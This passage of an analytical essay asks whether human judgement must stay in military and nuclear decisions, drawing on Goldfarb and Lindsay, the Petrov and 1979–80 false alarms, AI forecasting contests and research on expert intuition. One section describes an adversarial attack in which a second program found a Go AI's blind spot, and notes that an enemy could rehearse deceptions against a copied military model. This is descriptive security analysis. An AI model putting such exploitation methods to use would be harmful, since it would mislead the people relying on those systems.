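A government could set the ratio of L to W in peacetime and program it into a machine. Armed forces already do this for smaller decisions. Israel's Iron Dome air defence system calculates where an incoming rocket will land and is designed to save its interceptors for rockets that threaten people or important sites. People decided beforehand that a rocket landing in an empty field matters little, so nobody has to decide this again for every rocket.

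Goldfarb and Lindsay accept this. They write that if people can state exactly when an action is right, one act of judgement can cover many cases, and authority moves up to the commander who sets the rule. Their argument therefore shows that the values must come from people, but not that a person must be present when the machine applies them, which the governments' pledges require for nuclear weapons.

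Goldfarb and Lindsay need cases where fixing the payoffs in advance fails. One is when the value of an outcome depends on details that nobody listed. They compare this to medicine, where some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, but the right treatment for depression or high blood pressure varies with the patient. Similarly, destroying a bridge may be worth a great deal one day and nothing the next, if by then refugees are crossing it and the army has decided it needs the bridge for its own advance.

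Agrawal and colleagues call this loss the flexibility gap. In their 2025 model, an automated system has some fraction of the judgement a person would bring to the particular case, and must make up the difference by being cheaper or more consistent. They conclude that better tools can make full automation less attractive, because people also perform better with them.

However, they define the fraction so that it can never exceed one, which assumes that a person on the spot is at least as good at valuing outcomes as any rule. This is doubtful in war. A platoon leader who has just lost two friends may value a civilian's life less than he did a week earlier or will a week later. Armies write rules of engagement partly because they don't trust what soldiers will want in the middle of a battle.

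An enemy can also exploit fixed payoffs. If a system never fires within 200 metres of a hospital, the enemy will put its rocket launchers beside hospitals. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect adversaries to choose targets and tactics like this, which make the other side's values harder to apply. A human commander faces the same dilemma but can reconsider the rule that afternoon, while a machine keeps applying the rule until somebody changes it, which may take an hour or a month, depending on the organisation.

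### Leaders who don't yet know what they want

Fixing payoffs also assumes that leaders know them. In January 1950, the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a line in the Pacific that the United States would defend, which left out South Korea. North Korea invaded in June, and within a week President Truman had committed American troops to defending the South. A machine given the government's stated priorities in January would probably have recommended staying out.

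Truman may have decided to defend South Korea because his predictions changed, not because the threat of losing it showed him how much he valued it. He feared that letting the invasion succeed would encourage the Soviet Union to attack elsewhere, and a machine could in principle have updated that forecast while keeping its payoffs fixed. The two explanations are hard to separate because the value of defending South Korea depended mostly on what would follow, so anyone setting the payoff in advance would also have been making a forecast.

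The values that leaders discover in a crisis aren't always better than the ones they held before. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to go to the Sirens when he heard them. A government might reasonably prefer the view of nuclear war it formed over several calm months to one it forms in ten minutes. But a leader who is about to kill millions of people may grasp for the first time what so many deaths mean, and a rule written in peacetime would not let him act on that understanding.

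### When the machine recommends an action

Prediction was easier to separate from valuation in 2020, when most military AI labelled images or radar tracks. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, gives the example of a weather program, which can estimate the chance of rain but can't decide whether someone should carry an umbrella, because that depends on how much the person minds getting wet. A language model, however, will answer the umbrella question without being given this person's preferences, because its training text contains many accounts of people who mind getting wet.

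Lindsay is technically right to count this as statistical prediction too, but a prediction of what a sensible adviser would recommend contains a valuation. Suppose a language model recommends waiting when the chance of a real attack is 10% and launching when it is 20%. Its recommendations imply that L is between four and nine times W, although no official chose that ratio. Officials could find the ratio by asking the same question with different probabilities. If the answer changed with the wording of the question, the model would have no stable valuation, which would be a good reason not to take its advice.

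Goldfarb has partly revised his view. In a podcast interview, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks*, he said that he had not anticipated how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. He also agreed that a machine with enough data could, in principle, learn to predict human judgement. But he sees limits, because there may never be enough data, people's tastes change, and nobody can observe what would have happened after a different choice. All three limits apply to going to war, which leaders do rarely, for changing reasons, and without ever seeing the alternative. They apply much less to choosing targets, which a headquarters may do hundreds of times a month.

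He also warned that an organisation choosing an AI supplier is delegating to that supplier the job of understanding what matters. A defence ministry that plans operations with a commercial language model gets the priorities the developer trained into the model, along with whatever the training text contained. His advice to companies, which would also be sensible for a general staff, is to work out what they want before they talk to a vendor, because otherwise the vendor will persuade them to want what it sells.

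In the interview, Goldfarb also seems to use "judgement" differently from how he used it in 2020. One of the hosts described a machine that has learned that umbrellas mean rain and then sees the Hong Kong protests, where people carried umbrellas as a symbol. Goldfarb called the machine's mistake a failure of prediction, and said judgement is deciding how much trouble to take to avoid such mistakes. But in 2020 he and Lindsay had said that people use judgement to notice when military data stop being relevant, which looks like the skill the machine lacked.

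On another occasion he defined judgement much more broadly, as "anything that affects a decision other than prediction or data", according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI Can Lead to Better Predictions*. Machines can never acquire judgement in that sense, because anything they learn to do will then count as prediction. The claim that judgement stays with people would therefore be true by definition, and would not help a defence minister decide which tasks people should keep.

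Agrawal still maintains that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs, as he told Jim Euchner in *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Language models can rank outcomes and defend the ranking, but they can't make it the one that a country's citizens want. Goldfarb's fallback argument is similar, that machines that exist to serve people need people to tell them what people want. That is a good reason for officials to choose the values, but it depends on whose values should count rather than on any lack of ability in machines.

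### Why institutions may matter more than algorithms

Lindsay has since argued that the success of automation depends less on the algorithm than on the institutions around it. He uses "institutions" to mean the rules and shared practices that let people cooperate, such as standards for recording data and procedures for settling disputes about goals. A ride-hailing company can automate routing and billing because it has standardised maps, records of past trips and a clear idea of what makes a good trip. In an example from Goldfarb and Lindsay, described by Georgia Tech, the mining company Rio Tinto can run self-driving trucks because its traffic data are plentiful and predictable.

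War makes data less reliable, because enemies hide, lie and jam each other's sensors. It also makes goals harder to agree on, as ministers, allies and voters argue about what they are fighting for. Lindsay therefore expects automation to work best in the parts of an armed force that most resemble a peacetime office, such as logistics, personnel and medicine. A program that manages the movement of spare parts between depots may be useless for choosing a convoy's route through a valley where the enemy is laying ambushes.

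Lindsay tests tasks against this idea using eight conditions for successful machine learning, which the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published in 2017. They include many past examples, clear feedback on results, and a problem that doesn't change quickly. Lindsay finds that war easily meets only one of the eight, a tolerance for error, and that nuclear operations and hostage rescues don't meet even that one. He also notes that if AI speeds up war, as many people expect, it will make the problem change faster and so make itself less effective.

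The list is out of date in ruling out tasks that need long chains of reasoning and wide background knowledge, since language models have become much better at those. But most of Lindsay's case still holds, because better reasoning doesn't supply missing data or settle an argument about war aims.

He also draws on an older dispute. In 1985, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. Parnas argued that nobody could test its software under realistic conditions before the one war in which it had to work. Military software usually becomes reliable because people repair it in use, and Parnas described programmers flying out to navy ships by helicopter and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave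 no time for such repairs. Parnas was writing about programs made of explicit rules, but a trained network would be just as hard to test and to repair in time.

Iron Dome is a useful comparison because it also shoots down incoming weapons. Its engineers have had thousands of real rockets to learn from and can correct the software between attacks. This fits Lindsay's account, but institutions are only part of the explanation, because short-range rockets are also much easier to hit than intercontinental missiles.

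His account could become circular if people called a task institutionalised only after seeing that automation had worked. Scoring tasks against the eight conditions beforehand would avoid this. It would probably also show that some decisions to kill are easier to automate than the table suggests. An army that has controlled a territory for years may have a lot of data, such as population registers and phone records, and a lot of agreement in the form of a fixed procedure for approving targets.

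Lindsay thinks that some of the most promising political uses of AI are in censorship and surveillance by authoritarian governments, which have the data and little internal disagreement about what they want. Having data and an agreed goal does not make the goal a good one. A decision to start a war is at the other extreme, since wars are rare and governments are usually divided about them. But rarity is also a problem for human advisers, who have to learn from the same few wars.

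## Crises without precedent

Classifiers and language models learn from past cases, but the most dangerous crises have few or no precedents. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, when Japan had no nuclear weapons. No two states have fought a nuclear war with each other, so there is no record of how leaders act once one begins. Critics of military AI conclude that a person could still reason through such a crisis but a machine could not.

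### Guessing at an explanation

*We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (Hunter and Bowen, 2023) argues that commanders depend on a kind of inference that machine learning cannot perform, however much data or computing power it has. Machine learning relies on induction, which extends a pattern. If every convoy that stopped at a crossroads last month was delivering food, the next one to stop there probably is too. Command needs abduction, or inference to the best explanation, which starts from a surprising fact and looks for an explanation that would make it unsurprising.

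The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce set out the form of the reasoning. Somebody observes a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course. So there is reason to suspect that A is true. Suppose a convoy stops at a crossroads at three in the morning with its lights off. It may be carrying weapons, or the drivers may be hiding from bandits, or the army's own curfew may have frightened them. A tally of earlier convoys doesn't contain these explanations, so somebody has to think of them and then choose between them.

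The Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, an essay by two teachers at the US Army War College, makes this argument and adds that generative models will, by design, inhibit novel recommendations in unforeseen circumstances. But Gerras and Hill (2025), also at the college, expect military AI to surpass even the most experienced commanders.

Hunter and Bowen are right that induction and abduction differ, but how a system learned doesn't determine what it can do. If someone asks a language model why a convoy might stop in the dark, it will offer all three explanations and several more. It may still choose badly between them, but the difference between induction and abduction doesn't establish whether it will.

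### An opponent who studies the machine

Some crises are new because an enemy has made them so. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a program that could beat any professional. He used a tactic discovered by a second program, which researchers had trained to find the first one's weaknesses. He slowly surrounded a group of the program's stones while playing elsewhere on the board as a distraction. A human player would have seen the danger, but the program did not respond until it was too late. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested several defences against such attacks, but newly trained attacking programs still beat the defended ones.

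People fall for tricks as well. In 1944 the Allies invented an army group in south-east England, and German commanders held divisions near Calais for weeks after the landings in Normandy. But an enemy who obtains a copy of a model can rehearse a deception against it a million times first, which the Allies could not do with the German high command. A deception that fools one copy will probably fool the rest.

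Knowing how a machine makes decisions does not always let an opponent beat it. Libratus, a poker program, beat four leading professionals in 2017 by approximating a strategy that does not lose on average, even to an opponent who knows it. Its designers could compute such a strategy because the rules of poker list every legal move, but a government in a crisis can do something that nobody has listed.

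### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the command centre outside Moscow that received data from the Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and within minutes it reported four more. It gave the alert its highest reliability rating. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and relations with Washington were very bad. Petrov was supposed to report an attack up the chain of command immediately, as Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) recount in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. Instead, he telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

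Stanislav Petrov later explained why he had judged the 1983 missile alert to be false. He told the Washington Post in 1999 that nobody starts a war with only five missiles, and that he had a funny feeling in his gut. He knew that the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. In 2013 he told the BBC that the alert was suspiciously clean, since it had passed nearly thirty levels of checks. Another group of operators had told him that they could see no missiles, although protocol required him to go by the computer.

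Petrov's reasoning fits Peirce's pattern. A malfunction would explain why the system reported so few missiles and why the other operators saw nothing. He did not know what had gone wrong. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missiles. He also could not wait for the ground radars, which would detect a missile only after it rose above the horizon, leaving little time to respond. He told the BBC that he had never been sure, and he put the odds at about even. He knew he was right only after about twenty minutes, when nothing had landed.

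He gave these accounts sixteen and thirty years later, knowing that his decision had turned out well, and they may be tidier than his thinking was that night. He also believed that his colleagues, professional soldiers trained to obey orders, would have reported an attack. If he was right, the case is evidence of what one engineer contributed, but a poor argument for relying on human officers in general.

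Nazir and Imtiaz write that a retaliatory strike would have been almost certain if Petrov had reported the attack. That is probably too strong. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could decide to use nuclear weapons based on data from a single system, and that ground radars and other sources would have to confirm the warning. Russia had an obvious interest in saying so, but Petrov's superiors could also have doubted the satellites.

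### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado, at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The data came from a training tape. Officers convened an emergency conference, and fighters took off. The aircraft built to carry the president in a nuclear war also took off, without him on board. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, found that none had detected a launch, and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false.

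In the early hours of 3 June 1980, the screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, then many more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. This time the numbers changed with no sensible pattern, and different headquarters saw different attacks. Officers again checked with the warning sites, which again reported detecting nothing. The same fault produced another alarm three days later. Engineers traced the fault to a failed 46-cent computer chip, which had been putting 2s in messages where there should have been 0s.

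Robert Gates, later the US defence secretary, writes in his memoirs that one such alarm reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. An aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say 220 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked for confirmation, and the aide rang back to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone the president when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems showed no launches. Writers often date the story to 1979, but the time of the call fits June 1980 better.

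The officers in these American cases followed a procedure and did not need Petrov's independence of mind. They compared the display with the sensors that were supposed to be feeding it. The check worked without anyone knowing about the tape or the chip. An AI system with its own line to each radar station could have made the same comparison.

The repairs guarded against far fewer kinds of error than the check did. After 1979 the air defence command set up a separate site for testing software, which made another accident with a tape less likely but did not protect against a faulty chip.

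### Could anyone have written the rule beforehand?

Petrov's reasons for doubting the alert are easy to program now. A warning system could give less weight to any alert that shows only a few missiles, comes from a new sensor or is not confirmed by a second kind of sensor. Defenders of human judgement can object that these rules are obvious only in hindsight.

But Petrov's reasons were general ones for doubting an alarm, and none involved sunlight or clouds. A careful engineer could have listed them all before the satellites went into service. The Soviet designers had years to do so, yet they produced a system that gave a false alarm its highest rating. This is good evidence that designers miss things, but weaker evidence that they could not have foreseen them.

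Weighing the reasons is harder than listing them. Five missiles are too few to disarm the Soviet Union, but they might be enough to kill its leaders before a larger attack. Soviet officials feared such a strike in 1983, with American Pershing II missiles due to arrive in West Germany that autumn. An enemy who learned of a rule to discount small attacks would also know to begin a war with one. Petrov had to decide which consideration mattered more, and he thought he had about an even chance of being right.

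People also remember the cases when somebody was right to doubt the machine. On 7 December 1941, two American soldiers at a radar station in Hawaii saw the largest group of aircraft they had ever picked up and reported it by telephone. Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, who took the call, knew that American bombers were due from California. He decided that the radar had found those bombers and told the soldiers not to worry. The aircraft were on their way to bomb Pearl Harbor. Like Petrov, Tyler had used what he knew about the world to explain away an alarming reading.

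People who doubted nuclear alarms have always been right, because no nuclear missile attack has ever happened. A program that classified every warning as false would also have been right every time so far, but it would be useless as a warning system, and an enemy who knew about it could attack without fear of prompt retaliation.

### Forecasting contests

Asking people and machines to forecast events that haven't happened yet is a better test of how they handle new situations, and the results have changed a great deal in the past year. ForecastBench, an ongoing contest, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Epoch AI explains that 50% on ForecastBench's scale is an uninformed guess and 100% is perfect. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*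 reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. Harford's Arabic-language column *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟* ("AI can predict the future. Should we let it?") gives scores of 68.9 for the superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for ordinary members of the public.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, in which the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, although they do better in teams. The company has a commercial interest, but the institute concedes that its comparison grows less reliable with time. Some systems may also be copying prices from the prediction markets that supply half the questions. When researchers showed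 the market prices to GPT-4.5, an older model, its forecasts matched them almost perfectly.

The forecasting platform Metaculus tests bots against live human opponents. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on 99 questions from early 2026. The professionals won by 1.25 points a question, a margin small enough to be chance. On a yes-or-no question, that is roughly the difference between giving the true outcome a 50% chance and giving it 50.6%. A year earlier the lead was 20 points, or roughly the difference between 50% and 61%. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

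In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the cup covers only about four months.

All these contests mix geopolitics with questions about oil prices, elections and car sales. The evidence on war alone is thinner and less favourable to machines. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) examined 120 cases in Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, five of which ended in escalation. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, missed all five, including the escalation in Israel in October 2023. A simple statistical model predicted all five using eleven numbers about recent events, without the country's name. Its score implies that it also raised 17 false alarms.

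Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested newer models on the war with Iran, which began after the models' training ended. They gave the models the public news available at each of 11 moments in the war's first days and asked 42 questions whose answers could later be checked against events. The models often reasoned well about deterrence and military constraints. They were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political questions involving many actors and ambiguous signals, where leaders most need help.

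A leader deciding whether to strike also needs answers to conditional questions, such as "If we strike, will Iran attack a base?", and not only to ordinary ones like "Will Iran attack a base this month?" According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions about a year ago, and researchers in the field still think they trail the best people.

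Even so, it has become hard to maintain that forecasting new events takes an ability that only people have. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with a company that builds AI forecasting systems says he now thinks hard-to-quantify judgement matters less than he once thought. He argues that people often use it because a proper analysis would take them a week, whereas a machine can do the analysis in half an hour. His explanation works best for events with a history to analyse, such as elections and border clashes, and much less well for a nuclear exchange.

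### New mathematics

AI systems can also produce ideas that nobody has had before. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he found it with Claude, which he said far outpaced him near the end. The model had no earlier proof to copy, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that generative models are bound to suppress novelty.

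Forecasters had thought such a result unlikely. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, before the year ended. Things with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, but it also reports that both groups have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. Human forecasters therefore didn't have much of an advantage over AI when precedent was a poor guide.

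A computer can check an answer in mathematics, but not in a crisis. Alpöge's proof was written in Lean, a language in which a program verifies each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Wrong guesses do little harm when a program can check them. Squishy Computer's *LLMs for theory-building* suggests that pattern-finding can stand in for abduction in this way, with the model producing a great many guesses and the checker throwing out the wrong ones. A government cannot use this method in a crisis, because it cannot carry out many strikes and discard the ones that fail.

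Some questions in a crisis can be checked. In 1979, 1980 and 1983 the question was whether missiles were in the air, which radar will settle if there is time. It may be impossible to tell whether the other side's leader is bluffing until after the decision, if then. Machines should therefore be more useful for judging alarms than for judging intentions. Squishy Computer also notes that training on checkable problems seems to improve a model's reasoning in general. If so, the gap may narrow, though it would be hard to measure by how much.

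### Scenarios that make escalation look likely

When a crisis has no precedent, planners can simulate it. A language model can write a thousand versions of a crisis over Taiwan in an afternoon, including troop movements and speeches. Nazir and Imtiaz warn against "synthetic foresight", in which repeated modelling makes an unlikely escalation seem normal. Suppose a program finds that striking first is the best move in six out of ten simulated crises. When planners use that figure to assess a real crisis, they start to see it as a probability.

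The six in ten figure reflects the program and its instructions. If the staff asked for crises that get out of hand, most of the scenarios will get out of hand. People may know this and still be swayed by the scenarios. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning, and each group then thought its imagined winner more likely to win. The danger grows if the planners act on their impression. They might put bombers on alert as a precaution, and the other side might take this for preparation to attack and disperse its missiles. The program would then treat the dispersal as evidence that its scenario was coming true.

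The argument is plausible, but nobody has documented a real crisis in which this happened. Military officers have played war games with maps and dice for two centuries, and they too can mistake a game for a forecast. AI mainly makes the scenarios more numerous and more polished. Planners also have good reason to imagine unlikely attacks, as Pearl Harbor showed. Models do not always lean towards escalation, either. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the models at first predicted that the war with Iran would be contained quickly, and moved towards predicting a longer conflict only as the news came in.

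As a safeguard, a planning staff could use one system to generate possible scenarios and another, with a tested forecasting record, to estimate how likely each one is. This could work reasonably well for a border clash or a blockade, but no system or person has a tested record of forecasting nuclear war.

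## What experience contributes

Defenders of human judgement can respond to the forecasting results by arguing that an experienced commander does more than forecast. After twenty years of service, he may know what to do before he can explain why. Psychologists have studied this ability in people who do dangerous jobs and have a fairly good idea of when to trust it.

### Recognising the situation

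In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how fire crew commanders decide when there is no time to compare options. Most commanders thought of only one option, rather than the two the researchers had expected, as Kahneman and Klein recall in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009).

On Klein's account, a commander arriving at a burning house recognises a kind of fire he has met before. That brings to mind an action that should work, such as sending a crew through the front door with a hose. He then imagines carrying it out. If he foresees a problem, such as stairs that won't hold, he changes the plan. He turns to the next most plausible action only if he can't fix the plan. He takes the first plan that would work, which may not be the best one.

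In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes a lieutenant fighting what looked like a small kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the living room was hotter than it should have been, and the fire was strangely quiet. He ordered his men out without knowing what was wrong, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement. Klein explains the lieutenant's decision by saying that the scene didn't fit any pattern the lieutenant knew, though the lieutenant himself credited extrasensory perception.

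Experienced military commanders seem to work in much the same way. Thunholm, a Swedish researcher, writes that they decide by recognition and mental simulation, contrary to what traditional planning models prescribe.

Recognition can also go badly wrong. In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Crew members, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's data showed it climbing. The disaster prompted the US Navy to start a research programme on decisions under stress.

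### Does intuition need a body?

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Something in the situation prompts the expert to recall information that supplies the answer. Simon and the psychologist William Chase estimated that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. If Simon is right, a machine can have intuition, provided it has learned enough patterns and retrieves the right one.

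The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this left out most of what an expert has. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described five stages from novice to expert, in which people start with rules and gradually stop using them. They reported that Air Force instructors taught trainee pilots to scan the instruments in a fixed order but didn't follow that order themselves. They thought an expert responds to the whole situation because he has acted in many like it and has cared how each one turned out.

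Trained networks don't depend on explicit rules either, so that half of the argument no longer counts against machines. But Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs, desires and emotions and had a body like theirs. Otherwise it might learn from the same examples but group new cases in ways no person would. The Go program that overlooked a slow encirclement any human player would have noticed is a fair example of this.

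Having a body probably matters more for decisions made on the scene than for those made by a president. The fire lieutenant felt the heat, and a platoon leader on a village road may notice that no children are playing outside. A president learns about a crisis almost entirely through words, maps and pictures, which a machine can also receive. Dreyfus's point about bodies is therefore a better argument for keeping a human as platoon leader than as president, though his point about caring applies to both.

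### What commanders say about their own decisions

Sjøgren (2022) draws on 30 interviews with current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers in *What Military Commanders do and how they do it*. He concludes that commanders make the key decisions by professional judgement, while a staff left to itself tends to follow the procedure and produce a textbook plan.

In a shorter version for *The Three Swords* (2023), the magazine of NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, Sjøgren quotes the Dutch general Mart de Kruif on an exercise in Germany in 1996. De Kruif commanded a battalion and defended strictly by doctrine, down to the standard three-to-one force ratio. The opposing force crushed his battalion because it could tell what he would do. Sjøgren writes that failures of this kind were the most formative experiences the generals described.

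The interviews show how generals understand their work, but they can't show whether the generals' intuitions are good. Everyone Sjøgren spoke to had a successful career, and nobody compared their decisions with those of a staff or a machine. Sjøgren thinks the commander's job is to give the staff direction and push it out of its routine, and he doesn't claim that the commander is necessarily the better decision-maker. James Mattis, a US Marine general, told him that people laugh even at a general's stupid jokes, so a general needs a few contrarians around.

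Commanders can also write down some of their experience. David Petraeus, who commanded US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, said he wrote templates for his planning guidance well before an operation and then adapted them to what he found. A language model could easily fill in such a template, but deciding which parts to change is harder. A model trained mainly on doctrine might well repeat de Kruif's mistake, unless it had practised against an opponent who exploited its predictability.

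### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman's interest in intuitive judgement, unlike Klein's, began with its failures. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army in the 1950s, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the predictions were almost worthless, but he remained just as sure about each new candidate.

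He and Klein expected to disagree in their joint paper, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain cues that reliably indicate what will happen or what will work, even if nobody can name them. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Feeling confident is not a reliable sign that either condition holds. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

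A fighter pilot meets both conditions. The aircraft obeys the same physics on every flight, and a bad landing is obvious at once. But these are also good conditions for a machine to learn in. In 2020 a program built by the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five to nil in simulated dogfights organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. (The program always knew exactly where its opponent was, which it would not in a real fight.)

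The case of a battalion commander is mixed. Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker, because in both, good moves reliably improve the odds without guaranteeing success. A large exercise gives a commander feedback within days, but the opposing force isn't the enemy he will meet, and a real enemy changes its methods as soon as the commander learns to recognise them. His skill is also likely to be uneven. He may be excellent at placing tanks but poor at judging whether a village elder is lying, and not notice where his expertise stops. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule among professionals.

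A president in a nuclear crisis meets neither condition. There have been only a few such crises, involving different leaders, weapons and quarrels, so they probably share no reliable cues. Kahneman and Klein say that long-term political forecasting has practically no valid cues. A ten-day crisis may be somewhat more predictable, but a president has no way to practise handling one. He can rehearse the procedure for ordering a launch, but the rehearsal won't show him how the other side would respond.

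Even a real crisis gives poor feedback on the advice people gave. In October 1962 several of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to attack Cuba, where the Soviet Union was installing missiles. Americans learned only in 1992 that nuclear warheads for short-range weapons had already been on the island, where Soviet troops could have used them against an invasion. Until then, an adviser who had favoured invading could still believe that an invasion would have been fairly safe.

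The argument from experience is therefore weakest for the decisions with the highest stakes, but that doesn't make a machine the better choice. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with those of a formula or other mechanical method. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Formulas can do better than people even when the cues are weak, because they use the cues consistently. But a formula needs a body of similar cases and a reliable measure of success, and neither exists for nuclear crises.

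### Knowing one's advisers

A president can still have experience of his advisers, which meets the two conditions better. In April 1961 Kennedy approved the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which failed within three days. Afterwards he trusted the CIA and the military less, and in 1962 he resisted the Joint Chiefs of Staff when they pressed for air strikes. Similarly, Petrov had no experience of nuclear war but knew that his satellites were new.

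In *No Substitute for Experience*, Saunders (2017) develops this idea into a theory of how the balance of experience between leaders and advisers affects decisions in war. She argues, in part, that experienced leaders are better at monitoring their advisers. She compares the American wars against Iraq of 1991 and 2003. George H. W. Bush had been ambassador to the United Nations, director of the CIA and vice-president, while his son had been governor of Texas. Dick Cheney and Colin Powell held senior posts under both, which makes it easier to see what difference the president made. But this is only one pair of wars, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 came between them. The presidents' aims also differed, since the father wanted to expel Iraq from Kuwait and the son wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government.

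Broader evidence that advisers matter comes from *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2023), which assembled records of 2,685 deliberations between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. It argues that advisers' leanings for or against force shape what the state does through the counsel they give. A president who can't tell a hawkish adviser from a well-informed one will end up adopting some of the policy the hawkish adviser prefers.

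This seems a better argument for human experience than any claim about a president's intuition about nuclear crises. It also raises a problem for a president who takes advice from a language model, because he would need to have seen the model be right and wrong many times, on questions whose answers he later learned. A developer may replace the model before then.

### Leaders who are readier to fight

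Experience can also make a leader more willing to use force. For *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* (2014), Horowitz and Stam collected the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004. Former rebels and leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were among the most likely to start wars and lesser military disputes. Horowitz and Stam developed the research with Cali Ellis in a book, *Why Leaders Fight* (2015).

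Michael Horowitz gave Kaiser Wilhelm II and Saddam Hussein as examples of the first group in the University of Pennsylvania's *Political Science Prof at Penn Explores ‘Why Leaders Fight’*. His explanation is that such men absorbed the outlook of the armed forces "without facing the risk of death". With rebels, part of the explanation may be selection. Joining a rebellion is dangerous, and a rebel who ends up running the country has taken an enormous gamble and won. (Combat is no guarantee of restraint, since Hitler spent most of the First World War on the Western Front.)

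Age alone doesn't seem to make leaders more cautious. In *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, Horowitz, McDermott and Stam examined more than 100,000 pairings of states between 1875 and 2002. Older leaders were generally more likely to start disputes and to escalate them, although the pattern reversed in regimes built around one ruler. Age is only a rough proxy for experience, however, and older leaders may start more disputes because they feel they are running out of time.

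Experience can affect different decisions about force in opposite ways. Christopher Gelpi and Peter Feaver, in *Speak Softly and Carry a Big Stick?* (2002), studied American disputes from 1816 to 1992. When more of the political elite were veterans, the United States started fewer disputes but used more force in those it did start.

All of these findings are correlations. A country that expects a war may choose a former officer to lead it, and former rebels often govern countries that already have violent neighbours. Wars are also so rare that a large relative difference can be a small absolute one. If a typical leader had a 2% chance of starting a war in a given year and a former officer without combat experience had a 3% chance, the officer would be 50% more likely to start one, but the difference would be only one percentage point.

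A leader's willingness to fight does not show that the leader decides badly. France did nothing when German troops marched into the Rhineland in 1936, and many historians think it should have acted. The research gives good evidence that leaders' pasts affect their choices, but no general reason to expect that experience improves those choices.

### Learning from records and games

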